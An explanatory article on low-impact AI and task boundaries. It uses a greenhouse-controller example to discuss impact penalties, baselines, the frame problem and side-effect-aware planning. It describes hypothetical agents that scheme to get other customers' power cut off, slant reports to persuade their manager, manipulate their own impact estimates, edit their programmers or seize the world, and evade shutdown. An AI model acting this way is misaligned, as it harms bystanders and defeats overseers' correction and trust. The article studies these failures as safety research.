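# How to Define the Boundary of an AI Agent's Task in Its World Model

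## What it means to keep an AI agent inside a task

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing actions, such as sending commands to machines, editing files, buying things or writing to people. Its user usually gives it a limited job and expects it to leave everything else alone. The task domain is the part of the world that the job is about, and the task boundary is the rule that separates the influence the agent may have on the world from the influence it may not have. This rule is hard to write because every action changes something, and the change spreads through the physical world until nothing it can reach is exactly as it would have been. A rule against all outside effects would therefore forbid all action, so a usable rule can forbid only some of them.

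Most of the research on this uses the terms "low impact" and "side effects". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the wider aim "domesticity". The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 14* summarises this as an AI having goals that limit the range of things it wants to interfere with.

### A greenhouse and a model of it

Suppose an agent controls the vents, heating and water valves of one greenhouse and must keep the air inside between 18 and 24 °C. The reservoir that feeds the valves, the town's demand for electricity, the neighbour's field, the weather and the greenhouse manager's instructions are all outside the task. Only water and crops may cross the task's boundary. The agent may use a fixed allotment of water, say 500 litres a day, and the manager may sell the crops that the warmth produces.

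The manager expects the agent to heat at night and open the vents at noon. A capable agent has other ways to succeed, such as persuading the manager to widen the band to between 5 and 40 °C. To compare plans like these, it needs a world model, an internal account of how the world is and how its actions change it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses the term broadly, for any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and so helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Such a model need not cover everything. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition, which suits boundaries better because it concerns what actions do. It defines a world model as any approximation, with bounded error, of the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the world moves from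 state s to state s′ when the agent takes action a. In the greenhouse, one such probability is the chance that the temperature will be 20 °C an hour after the agent turns the heater on at 12 °C.

A thermostat can work without knowing the probabilities of what its actions lead to, but an agent that handles goals of many steps cannot. Richens and colleagues proved that those probabilities can be reconstructed from such an agent's choices alone, with an error of at most √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))), where P is the true probability, n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent handles, and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. With δ at 0.1 and P at one half, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101. The guarantee is weakest for rare events, where it matters most for setting a boundary. For an event with a chance of one in a thousand,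 the bound at 101 steps is about 0.005, five times the probability itself, so an agent that models heating very well may still have a worthless model of a burst pipe that floods the neighbour's field. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state of the world to any other, which excludes irreversible damage, and that it sees the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the second assumption and extends the result to less general agents.

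A world model has an ontology, the set of things, properties and variables it uses to describe the world. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as the position of a vent or the level of the reservoir. One model of the greenhouse might have a single variable for air temperature, while another might divide the air into two hundred cells, each with its own. The instruction "between 18 and 24 °C" has one meaning in the first ontology, but in the second it could apply to the average temperature or to every cell. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a similar case, in which an agent must hold a region of space at a set temperature and its model represents temperature only as the movement of atoms. If a quantum model without atoms replaces the old one, the agent's goal no longer refers to anything.

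### Arrows, interventions, baselines

A causal graph draws the variables of a model as points, with an arrow from one to another where the first directly makes a difference to the second. Behind the arrows stand equations. A toy equation for the greenhouse might be

Inside = Outside + 4 + 8 × Heater − 3 × Vents,

where Heater and Vents are each 0 or 1 and the 4 stands for the degrees that the glass keeps in. On a night at 8 °C the heater with closed vents gives 20 °C. At 22 °C outside, open vents and no heating give 23. Arrows run into Inside from Outside, Heater and Vents, and from Inside onward to the crops.

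An intervention sets a variable from outside and leaves the rest of the mechanism unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) represents this by replacing the variable's equation with the chosen value. If the manager carries in a gas stove and holds the air at 20 °C, Inside = 20 replaces the equation above. This affects the crops but not the heater or the town's power demand. If the manager only observes 20 °C inside on an 8 °C night, that is evidence that the heater is on.

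The boundary of an agent's task depends on separating the effects of its actions from changes that have other causes. Suppose a town draws 4,000 kilowatts, plus 100 for each degree below 15 °C, plus 30 if the agent turns on the greenhouse heater. The town draws 730 kilowatts more on an 8 °C night with the heater on than on a 16 °C night with it off. The agent caused only 30 of those kilowatts. The cold caused the other 700, which the causal graph represents with a separate arrow from temperature to power demand. The graph also cannot show effects on variables it leaves out. If it omits groundwater, fertiliser may seep into the groundwater all year without the agent's model registering any effect.

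An agent's effects can only be defined relative to a baseline, the course of events they are compared with. The obvious baseline, the state of the world when the agent started, works badly because it penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. If rain fills the reservoir from 60 to 80 per cent, an agent penalized for every departure from 60 has a reason to drain it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates the same fault in a toy sushi restaurant, where the simulated agent took a dish off the conveyor belt to keep a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible.

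*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) instead compares the world with one in which the AI never came on. X is the event that a start signal reaches the AI, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. The signal passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so both events have some probability and we can condition on either. Because only noise in the gas decides whether the signal arrives, conditioning on X comes close to intervening, much as a coin flip does in a drug trial. This baseline doesn't penalize the agent for rain, but it has a fault that Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. Without the agent, the first frost kills the seedlings, so live seedlings are a departure from the baseline. An agent that has already been rewarded for a warm night can therefore reduce its penalty by opening the vents and letting the seedlings freeze.

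One can remove that incentive by comparing the result of each action with what would happen if the agent did nothing at that step. But in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue that doing nothing is not always safe, for example when an agent is driving a car on a highway. A greenhouse has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a valve is open when the agent stops acting, the water runs until somebody comes, and a wasteful plan looks careful compared with that baseline. Lindner and colleagues regard safe baselines for continuous control tasks as an open problem.

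### The impact penalty

With a baseline in place, the boundary can enter the agent's goal as a price. Armstrong and Levinstein write

U = u − μR.

The agent maximises U. The term u scores the task, and R is the impact penalty, which grows with the distance between the world with the agent and the baseline (they propose several ways to compute it). The factor μ sets how much task success it takes to offset one unit of impact.

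Armstrong and Levinstein require u to have an upper bound but leave R without one. Suppose u were the weight of tomatoes sold. A large enough harvest could then outweigh any impact, and an agent that could seize the reservoir and plant the neighbour's field would score higher by doing so. Now let u be the share of hours in which the temperature stays within the band, so that it runs from 0 to 1. Leaving the controls alone adds nothing to R, so the agent prefers a plan to idleness only if the plan raises u by more than μR. Since u can rise by at most 1, every plan with R above 1/μ scores lower than doing nothing, however well it works. Armstrong and Levinstein add that a score near the maximum should not be too hard to reach. An agent that already holds the band 99 per cent of the time can gain at most 0.01 from any further plan, so it will not accept more than 0.01/μ of extra impact.

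One could choose μ by starting with a very large value, at which the agent does nothing, and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe, because the agent may go straight from doing nothing to behaving dangerously. The invented numbers below show how that can happen. In the scheming plan, the agent heats as usual and also gets the power company to cut off other customers first in a shortage.

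| Plan | u | R, counting the sale of crops | R, exempting the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary heating | 0.95 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Heating and scheming | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

If R counts the sale, the agent idles at any μ above 0.3 and schemes at any μ below it. No setting makes ordinary heating the best plan, because the permitted sale has a much larger impact than the small amount the scheme adds. If the sale is exempt, μ has a safe range, from 0.5 to 1.1. So part of the difficulty of tuning μ comes from what the penalty counts. Exemptions may not solve the whole problem. Armstrong and Levinstein also worry that the mere fact that an AI acted could be reported and discussed until no useful action has a low impact.

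### Four choices

A boundary can be an impact penalty, a flat prohibition, or a list of permitted routes. Whoever writes one has to decide four things, whatever its form.

1. Which variables are outside. The manager would name the reservoir and the field at once, and might forget the groundwater, or her own instructions. Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia-style article on the subject, calls this choice value-laden: which variables matter depends on what people care about, and no short formula captures that. The hope behind low impact is to avoid the full list by building an agent that disturbs few variables of any kind.
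2. What counts as influencing them. If any causal difference counts, the heater's 30 kilowatts are a breach and so is a warm draught from the vents. One can require instead a change above some size, or a predictable influence, meaning a difference to the probabilities that the agent can compute, which also deals with the chaotic spread of small disturbances. The baseline belongs to this choice.
3. Which consequences may cross. The manager wants the sale of the crops, and presumably wants customers to enjoy them. Arbital's case is an AI whose task is to paint all cars pink. People should notice the colour, so some consequences of success need an exemption. Exempt all of them, however, and the exemption covers paint made of self-replicating nanomachines.
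4. Whose concepts state the rule. "The neighbour's field" is the manager's phrase. The agent plans over variables that it may have learned from sensor data, and perhaps no combination of them matches the phrase. An agent that knows the manager's instructions only as two numbers, 18 and 24, has nothing in its ontology that marks those numbers as out of bounds.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, divide the problem differently, into three parts. The baseline problem is choosing a default world for comparison. The impact measure problem is finding which differences from that world matter, given that any action rearranges countless atoms. The world model problem is that the agent must compute both the baseline and the departure from it with its own imperfect model, which may change as it learns.

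Naiff and Goel's impact measure covers most of the choice of outside variables, and their baseline is part of what counts as influence. Their world model problem includes two failures that are separate in the greenhouse example: a bad forecast of the reservoir's level, which better data would correct, and the lack of any variable for the reservoir, which a more accurate forecast of the other variables would not correct. They have no separate heading for permitted crossings, and let the value of the task offset the penalty for them, in a formula of the same shape as Armstrong and Levinstein's. Krakovna and colleagues do the same. In their example, breaking eggs for an omelette brings enough reward to outweigh the penalty, but breaking a vase to save a few steps does not. This approach is flexible, and the designer doesn't have to list the permitted crossings. But it makes the agent weigh reward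 against penalty even for crossings that are already permitted. The manager allows the agent 500 litres, and she doesn't want it to skimp on them to lower its penalty, or to use a 501st litre because the tomatoes are doing well.

Naiff and Goel's division reveals a weakness that is easy to miss in a list of choices. The agent's own model produces the estimate of impact, so the agent can lower its penalty by changing the model without reducing its actual impact. Naiff and Goel found little research on this problem.

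### Locks and permissions

An impact penalty puts the rule inside the agent's own goal. The manager can also impose a boundary from outside, with a flow limiter that shuts the pipe after 500 litres or an account that gives the agent no way to contact the power company. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), a blog post on Bostrom's book, gives his general terms for these two approaches. Motivation selection shapes an AI's motives, and capability control limits what it can do whatever its motives are.

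Locks have the advantage of not depending on the agent's forecasts. The flow limiter works the same whether the agent's model of the reservoir is right, wrong or tampered with. But locks make the agent less useful. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an analysis of agents that work across several organisations, recommends a locked-down operating scope for jobs like claims processing and standard customer queries, and notes that this makes the agent far less general. Locks also block only the routes that somebody thought of, and they cannot block a route that the job requires. For example, the greenhouse agent has to report temperatures to the manager, and a slanted report may be enough to persuade the manager to widen the band, so preventing this requires a boundary that the agent itself respects.

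Armstrong and Levinstein recommend sealing their AI in a box so that people cannot see whether it is running. Any visible difference to the world then comes from the AI's decisions, not its presence. Without the box, a manager who sees that the greenhouse controller is on may go away for the weekend, which is an effect of the controller's presence. A box can also restrain an AI, but in their design the penalty does that.

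## The frame problem: saying what an action leaves unchanged

To check a plan against a task boundary, an agent has to know what the plan leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Writing down what an action leaves unchanged proved surprisingly hard. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into this difficulty in 1969 while trying to express common-sense knowledge in logic so that a program could reason with it, and they named it the frame problem.

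They worked in the situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions. A situation is the state of the world at one moment, and a fluent is anything that can differ from one situation to the next, such as whether a vent is open. In one of their examples, a caller looks up a number in a phone book and dials it, and they wanted to prove that a conversation follows. Their premises covered the effects of looking up and dialling, but the proof failed because the premises did not rule out the caller's telephone vanishing while he read the phone book. They had to add a premise that anyone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

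Premises of this kind are called frame axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* estimates that a domain with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N of them, because most actions leave most properties unchanged. Suppose the greenhouse agent has 10 actions and its model has 50 properties, which makes 500 pairs of an action and a property. If each action changes two properties, 20 formulas describe the effects, and the other 480 pairs need frame axioms, such as one stating that turning on the heater doesn't unlock the door. Each property added to the model, such as the groundwater level, requires up to ten more.

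### Leaving everything else alone

The planning format STRIPS replaces all 480 frame axioms with one convention, which Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), set out as follows. A state s is the set of propositions that are true in it, and every proposition outside the set is false. Each action a has a list of preconditions, an add list and a delete list. If s contains all the preconditions, the next state is

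(s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a).

An action removes the propositions on its delete list from the state and adds those on its add list. Opening the vents deletes "vents closed" and adds "vents open", and the other 48 propositions carry over. Ten actions need about twenty entries. McCarthy and Hayes had already suggested a similar approach, listing the fluents an action changes and presuming that the rest of the "frame" stays as it was.

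The convention keeps action descriptions short by assuming that anything not listed stays the same. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard, and a spoon resting in the cup moves with it. In a plain STRIPS model, the spoon would still be in the cupboard unless somebody had foreseen the case and written it in.

Logicians wanted to formalise the common-sense law of inertia, the rule that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express a rule that allows for unlisted exceptions, because adding premises never removes a conclusion. For example, if we conclude that moving a chair leaves its colour unchanged, we should be able to withdraw that conclusion on learning that somebody moved the chair into a vat of paint. So researchers built nonmonotonic logics, in which new premises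 can remove old conclusions. One of them, McCarthy's circumscription, favours interpretations of a theory with as few exceptions to inertia as possible.

In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986), Hanks and McDermott tried such logics on a short story now known as the Yale shooting problem. At the start, a gun is unloaded and its target is alive. Somebody loads the gun, waits, and shoots. A shot from a loaded gun kills the target. By inertia the gun should stay loaded during the wait, so the target should die. Apart from the loading, inertia fails once in this story, when the target dies.

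Another story fits the premises equally well. The gun becomes unloaded during the wait, the shot does nothing, and the target lives. This story also breaks inertia only once, because the gun changes but the target does not. A logic that only minimises exceptions gives no reason to choose between the stories, so it can prove only that one of them happened. Hanks and McDermott found that the conclusions were much weaker than they had intended, and that neither using another of these logics nor representing time differently solved the problem.

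The same gap would matter for a boundary. Suppose the greenhouse agent opens the irrigation main, waits an hour and starts a pump, which floods the neighbour's field if the main is still open. A logic with the Yale defect does not rule out the main closing by itself during the hour, so an agent that rejects only plans that provably flood the field would accept this one.

### One axiom for each property

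Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, avoided the ambiguity by going through the model property by property. For each fluent F he wrote a successor state axiom:

F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s)).

Here do(a, s) is the situation after action a. The condition γ⁺ covers every way an action can make F true, and γ⁻ covers every way an action can make it false. So F holds after an action exactly when the action made it true, or when it was already true and the action did not make it false. For example, the gun is loaded after an action if the action was loading, or if the gun was already loaded and the action was not unloading. Waiting is neither, so the gun stays loaded and the shot kills the target. The greenhouse now needs 60 axioms, 50 for successor states and 10 for action preconditions, instead of 480 frame axioms and 20 effect axioms.

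The formula depends on a completeness assumption that γ⁺ and γ⁻ together cover every way the property can change. For example, one axiom might be that water runs after an action if the action was opening the valve, or if water was already running and the action was not closing the valve. This axiom is false in any greenhouse where a pipe can freeze, because ice can stop the water while the valve is open. The basic situation calculus cannot represent the frost. In their teaching slides, Brachman and Levesque (2005) list hidden outside actions, simultaneous actions and continuous actions among the things it leaves out.

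Reiter's subtitle calls the solution simple "sometimes", and one condition for it is that actions have no ramifications, which are implicit effects that follow from the laws of the domain and are not listed under the action itself. Identifying these effects is called the ramification problem. For example, opening a greenhouse vent on a cold night cools the air, which turns on an automatic heater and raises the town's electricity demand by 30 kilowatts. Most side effects that would worry the greenhouse manager are ramifications.

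The qualification problem concerns the conditions under which an action is possible and has its normal effect. McCarthy and Hayes listed ways in which the phone call could fail: the page might be torn out, the caller might be blind, the system might be out of order. They remarked that one can always think of more, so excluding each separately is impractical. Unstated qualifications matter for a task boundary because a plan that seems harmless can do harm when one of them fails to hold, as when the agent tries to close a valve that has rusted open.

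In *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, Thielscher (1999) accepts successor state axioms as a solution to the representational side of the frame problem, the size of the description, but treats the inferential side, the amount of computation, as a separate task. A program that applies successor state axioms one step at a time needs 5,000 inferences to find out what holds after 100 actions, because it has to carry each of the 50 properties through each step. Almost all of these inferences only establish that a property did not change. Thielscher's fluent calculus describes the update of the whole state, much as STRIPS does, so unaffected properties need no inference.

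With these and other methods available, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved", at least for logic-based AI. A wider problem that philosophers found in it remains contested.

### When to stop thinking

Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) describes a robot, R1, whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this but had not worked out that the bomb would come along. Two improved robots also fail, as the blog Conscious Entities summarises in *Global workspace beats frame problem* (2010). One is still trying to deduce all the implications of pulling out the wagon when the bomb goes off. The other tries to ignore irrelevant implications, and the bomb goes off while it is working out which ones those are.

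Jerry Fodor argued that we can't fix in advance the limits of what a reasoner should consider, because anything could turn out to be relevant to anything. Relevance also depends on the task. The robot with the teacup needs to know that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that the shelf is bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. Rules could specify which facts matter in which context, but the robot would then have to recognise the context, and Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to a regress of ever broader contexts.

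Drew McDermott answered that people also overlook consequences, as chess beginners do, so a machine may use a rough cut-off too. Fodor replied that this leaves open where the cut-off should go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed solution. Philosophers who think the mind computes over sentence-like representations still face the problem, while others, including Dreyfus, take it as a reason to reject that view. Researchers who don't use symbolic representations rarely encounter the logical version, although some philosophers argue that a version of the problem arises in neural networks too.

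A task boundary makes the frame problem smaller in one respect. R1 had to find whatever might matter, but the greenhouse manager has already named the field and the reservoir, so her agent only needs to find the consequences that reach them. It can search backwards from the field to whatever could wet it. Fodor's point still applies to the routes, because anything might turn out to be a way for water to reach the field, and the agent can only search the routes its model contains.

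### An assumption and a requirement

A frame axiom and a boundary can look almost identical. "Opening the main does not wet the neighbour's field" is a frame axiom, and "the agent must not wet the neighbour's field" is part of a boundary. The axiom is an assumption the modeller adopts to make reasoning manageable. It is not strictly true, since every action disturbs its surroundings slightly. The boundary is a requirement on the agent, and it applies however hard it is to meet.

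The convention that unlisted facts persist can make a boundary check pass even when the real action violates the boundary. Suppose that in a STRIPS model the action of opening the main deletes "main closed" and adds "main open" and "beds wet", but the real main also has an overflow pipe that leads into the field. The boundary requires "field dry" to hold at the end of every plan. Because the action doesn't delete "field dry", that fact persists into the computed final state, and the planner approves a plan that floods the field. The check can fail only for damage that somebody has entered on a delete list. Most of the side effects the boundary was meant to catch are ones nobody thought of, and for those the check passes by default.

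One remedy is to reverse the default for protected properties. The agent would assume that an action may have changed the field unless it has positive evidence that the action leaves the field alone. This brings back only some of the frame axioms. If 5 of the 50 greenhouse properties are protected, at most 5 × 10 = 50 claims of no effect need evidence, and the original default can handle the other 45 properties. Successor state axioms help with the bookkeeping because they put all the known causes of a wet field in one formula. This makes it easier for the manager to notice that the overflow pipe is missing, but doesn't guarantee it.

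Planning research has ways to write the requirement separately from the action descriptions. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (2022), Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues study plans in which a given formula must stay false throughout. Checking only the final state would miss a field that floods at noon and drains by evening. Their planner learns during its search which states lead unavoidably to the forbidden condition, and in a large set of experiments this was often better than only discarding states where the condition already holds. However, the prediction that the condition stays false still comes from the action descriptions, whether or not they include the overflow pipe.

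### Planners that avoid side effects

Some planning research reverses the default that an agent may change anything it hasn't been told to leave alone. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) considers a household agent whose user has said that some features of the house are free to change and others are locked, but has forgotten to mention the rest. The agent treats unmentioned features as locked until it has asked about them. It then looks for the best policy that keeps every locked or unmentioned feature at its initial value throughout.

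In their example the agent must turn off a switch on the other side of some rooms. The fastest route dirties a carpet. Two slower routes involve moving a box, b1 or b2, and opening a door, d2. The slowest goes around the boxes and only opens d2. Asking about everything would annoy the user, so Zhang and colleagues define a feature as relevant if, for some set of answers the user might give, the best policy would change it. The carpet, b1, b2 and d2 are relevant, while another box, b3, and another door, d3, are not, because no best policy changes them. Their algorithm finds the relevant features without trying every combination of answers, and here it skips 11 of the 16 subsets of the four relevant features. If the agent may ask only one question, about a few features at most, it picks the one that minimises its greatest possible regret at not having asked a different one. A follow-up, *Querying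 to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers the case where the agent has no safe policy yet, and aims to find one, or prove that none exists, by asking about as few features as possible.

Dennett's last robot could have used such a definition of relevance. But the definition works because Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent knows the complete model, including every feature and every effect of its actions, and is ignorant only of what the user minds. The starting-state baseline is also stricter here than in an impact penalty. If rain is certain to raise the reservoir, the agent has no permitted policy.

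Klassen and colleagues start from the STRIPS format and define a side effect as any change that isn't part of the goal. A fluent-preserving plan makes as few such changes as possible. They also define side effects on other agents in the same environment: a plan has a goal side effect if it makes another agent's goal unreachable, and a policy side effect if that agent's existing way of reaching the goal no longer works. In one test problem, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every cell it touches, after which a beaver and a raccoon can no longer enter those cells. The truck can clean up at most three cells.

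| Problem | Planning method | Changed facts | Others' plans broken | Others' goals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck and animals | Ordinary | 17 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Truck and animals | Fewest changed facts | 13 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Floor tiling | Ordinary | 6 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Floor tiling | Fewest changed facts | 2 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 |

Minimising the number of changed facts did not help the animals, and in the floor-tiling problem it blocked another agent's goal that ordinary planning had left reachable. When Klassen and colleagues minimised lost goals instead, the number of lost goals fell to 1 in the animal problem and 0 in the tiling problem. This method requires a list of the goals that others might have, which the planner's designer would have to supply, much as the greenhouse manager has to say what is outside.

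Irrelevant objects also made it much slower to find a plan that changes the fewest facts in the experiments. Klassen and colleagues added two irrelevant duplicates of every object to a storage problem. Ordinary planning still took 0.4 seconds, but setting up and solving the problem for the fewest changed facts went from about 8 seconds to 213. They attribute much of the growth in set-up time to a naive step in their program that lists every possible action for every object, so better engineering may reduce it.

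*Planning with Minimal Disruption* (2025) defines a plan's disruption as the number of facts that differ between the initial and final states, including the changes the goal requires. Every successful plan must make those changes, so they add the same constant to every plan's score, and disruption ranks plans exactly as the count of Klassen and colleagues does. The constant can be computed before planning. A plan whose disruption equals this constant has changed nothing the model can represent beyond what the goal requires.

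Fodor's "fridgeon" example shows why that last condition matters. He defined a fridgeon as any particle at a time when his fridge is switched on. Switching the fridge on or off therefore changes a fact about every particle in the universe. The claim that most actions leave most things unchanged depends on leaving fridgeons out of the ontology, and Fodor asked what principle justifies that.

Suppose the greenhouse agent must save the seedlings from frost, either by heating the air or by soaking the beds, which also floods the neighbour's field. If the model has one proposition for warm air, heating changes one fact and soaking changes two, "beds wet" and "field wet". If the model divides the air into 200 cells, heating changes 200 facts and soaking still changes two, so an agent that minimises the number of changed facts will flood the field. Klassen and colleagues mention that one could give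 some facts more weight than others, but the agent's choice would then depend on how those weights were set.

A symbolic planner cannot account for facts its model has no symbols for. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a representation rich enough to tell, for instance, whether a vase is broken, and that classical planning assumes nobody else acts and nothing else happens while the plan runs. Symbolic models tend to be hand-built for one task and often lack symbols for side effects. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues that incomplete goals may become an important problem for symbolic planners too. Models learned from data could have larger vocabularies, which would let a planner detect more side effects before acting, but they can also be wrong or incomplete. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian,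 Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) consider incomplete models inevitable for systems operating in the open world.

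## The butterfly-effect objection and the reply from predictability

A planner with too coarse a model overlooks side effects, like the greenhouse planner that had no entry for the overflow pipe. But in a very detailed model, every action has side effects nearly everywhere. Opening a vent stirs the air, the atmosphere amplifies the disturbance, and within a few months the weather differs from what it would have been with the vent shut, which changes harvests and journeys. The butterfly-effect objection to task boundaries is that if "influence" means any difference to the actual course of events, an agent influences nearly everything outside its task whatever it does.

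### How a vent changes the weather

Arbital's article on low impact, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, starts with the example of a twitching thumb, whose moving atoms slightly change the gravitational force on atoms across the galaxy. The greenhouse agent can't avoid such effects by declining to act. If it considers opening a vent and decides against it, its processor has still switched transistors and given off heat.

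These disturbances would hardly matter if they stayed small. In a chaotic system, though, two histories that start almost alike move apart exponentially. If δ₀ is the initial gap between them and T is the time in which a small gap doubles, the gap after a time t is

δ(t) = δ₀ × 2^(t/T).

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz estimated T for the atmosphere in *Atmospheric Predictability as Revealed by Naturally Occurring Analogues* (1969). He searched weather records for pairs of similar days, measured how quickly the weather diverged afterward, and extrapolated that very small differences would double in about 2.5 days.

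Suppose the vent sets 10 cubic metres of air, about 12 kilograms, moving at one metre per second. That air has 6 joules of energy. Spread over the whole atmosphere, which weighs about 5 × 10¹⁸ kilograms, this energy corresponds to a speed of 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ metres per second. The weather is thoroughly different once winds differ by about 10 metres per second, which is about 6.5 billion times as much. A difference that doubles every 2.5 days grows that much in just under 33 doublings, or 82 days. A disturbance with a speed a million times smaller needs only 20 more doublings, which take another 50 days.

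The real delay is probably shorter. In *The Predictability of a Flow Which Possesses Many Scales of Motion* (1969), Lorenz calculated that errors in small motions, such as those of single clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones. By his estimate, even the largest weather patterns become unpredictable after a few weeks, however small the initial error. The errors then stop growing, because two weather histories can hardly differ more than two random days from the same season.

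People's lives diverge too. A contributor to *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a 2019 discussion on the LessWrong forum, argues that the heat a computer gives off and the time people spend waiting for its output lead people to do things at different times, meet different people and have different children.

### Three results for an impact penalty

Suppose the penalty R in U = u − μR measures the distance between the actual history and the baseline. Arbital describes three ways this can go wrong.

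One is saturation, in which every action incurs the largest possible penalty. In the earlier greenhouse example, doing nothing scored 0.40 on the task, ordinary heating 0.95, and heating with a scheme against other electricity customers 1.00. If any action changes the weather completely, heating and scheming both have the maximum R, say 10. Scheming then beats heating by 0.05 at every μ. The agent schemes when μ is below 0.06 and idles when it is above. If the baseline is a world without the agent, idling also disturbs the weather, so all three plans have an R of 10 and the agent schemes at every μ.

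Lindner and colleagues call the pressure to do nothing an inaction incentive. They consider it less serious when an environment is sensitive only to atypical actions, such as firing a weapon, because a penalty can suppress these without hindering ordinary work. The atmosphere, however, is also sensitive to typical actions, such as moving about.

Saturation may also appear late. An agent in training may have a small causal model in which the heater affects only a few things, so its penalty ranks plans sensibly. If it later learns that every action affects every particle within reach, the penalty will stop distinguishing between plans. According to Arbital, the agent may by then be too intelligent for anyone to shut it down.

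Another result is chaotic permissiveness. If the vent will move all the air in the atmosphere anyway, a measure that counts moved air does not penalize the agent for moving it somewhere useful. The agent could deliberately cause a hurricane or destroy a target with lightning without increasing its measured impact.

The remaining result is a stasis incentive, a reason to keep the world from changing. An agent that can reduce R by cancelling its disturbances might build a weather-control system, or edit its programmers so that they behave as they would have without it. Arbital adds that an agent with several tasks might build the weather-control system during the first task, so that its later actions disturb the weather less.

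Yudkowsky had raised this objection years earlier, in a comment on Armstrong's (2012) *The mathematics of reduced impact*, which asked LessWrong readers to help define low impact mathematically. He wrote that a low-impact AI would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its butterfly effects. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the AI could always choose to do nothing. With u bounded between 0 and 1, it would be enough to find a measure that gives large-scale nanotechnology a penalty of at least 1 and some useful plans a smaller one.

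Yudkowsky answered that doing nothing isn't a single well-defined act. The AI could stay within whatever counts as doing nothing and still choose the timing of its display, or the radiation from its circuits, to serve its other goals. Christiano's reply does deal with the nanotechnology, provided the measure distinguishes a conquered planet from a slightly disturbed atmosphere. A measure of the distance between actual histories can't do that once it has reached its maximum.

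Armstrong also considered an AI that seizes the world and afterwards rearranges it to match the baseline. To prevent this, he proposed setting the penalty to the largest deviation at any time, so that later repairs could not reduce it. A commenter objected that in 10⁸ years the world will look very different from the baseline simply because people used the AI for something. The largest deviation would then always be huge, so the commenter suggested weighting deviations by e^(−t), which makes later ones count less.

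### Comparing probabilities instead of histories

Armstrong's post already contained a reply to most of this. In his set-up, a "master" AI writes the program for a "disciple" AI, and a random event X either lets the program through (X = 1) or erases it (X = 0). Before choosing a program, the master works out how probable each future is if X = 1 (P1) and if X = 0 (P0). The program's impact is the distance between P1 and P0, so it includes only influence the master can predict.

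Armstrong compared P1 and P0 over groups of worlds, because comparing them one fully specified world at a time would make every program seem to have the maximum impact. A world either contains a running disciple or doesn't, so nearly every world has a probability close to zero under P1 or under P0. He grouped the worlds with a coarse-graining, which treats worlds as the same when they agree on chosen measurements. The impact is then the sum of |P1(W) − P0(W)| over all groups W.

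The agent must estimate P1(W) and P0(W) separately and then subtract. Armstrong warned against estimating the difference between the two worlds directly, because somebody who suspects that X moves a hurricane would already know that the difference is large, even with no idea where the hurricane would go.

Suppose one storm will hit one of 100 stretches of coast, each equally likely, and that where it hits with the greenhouse vent open is independent of where it hits with the vent shut. There is a 99 per cent chance that the two locations differ. When they do, one stretch is hit only with the vent open and another only with it shut, so the expected number of stretches whose outcomes differ between the two histories is 2 × 0.99 = 1.98, out of a maximum of 2. But each stretch has a 0.01 probability of being hit whether the vent is open or shut, so the difference between the probabilities is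 0.

Now suppose the agent steers the storm towards one chosen stretch and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The probability for that stretch rises by 0.89, and the combined probability for the other 99 falls by 0.89.

| Action | Expected difference between histories | Difference between probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the vent | 1.98 | 0 |
| Steering the storm | 1.98 | 1.78 |

An ordinary vent opening and an attack on a town produce the same difference between histories, but comparing probabilities distinguishes them. This answers all three results, because the penalty does not saturate, deliberate steering incurs a large penalty, and the agent gains nothing by calming the weather, since opening its vent incurred no penalty to cancel. Freezing the weather would itself be a large predictable change.

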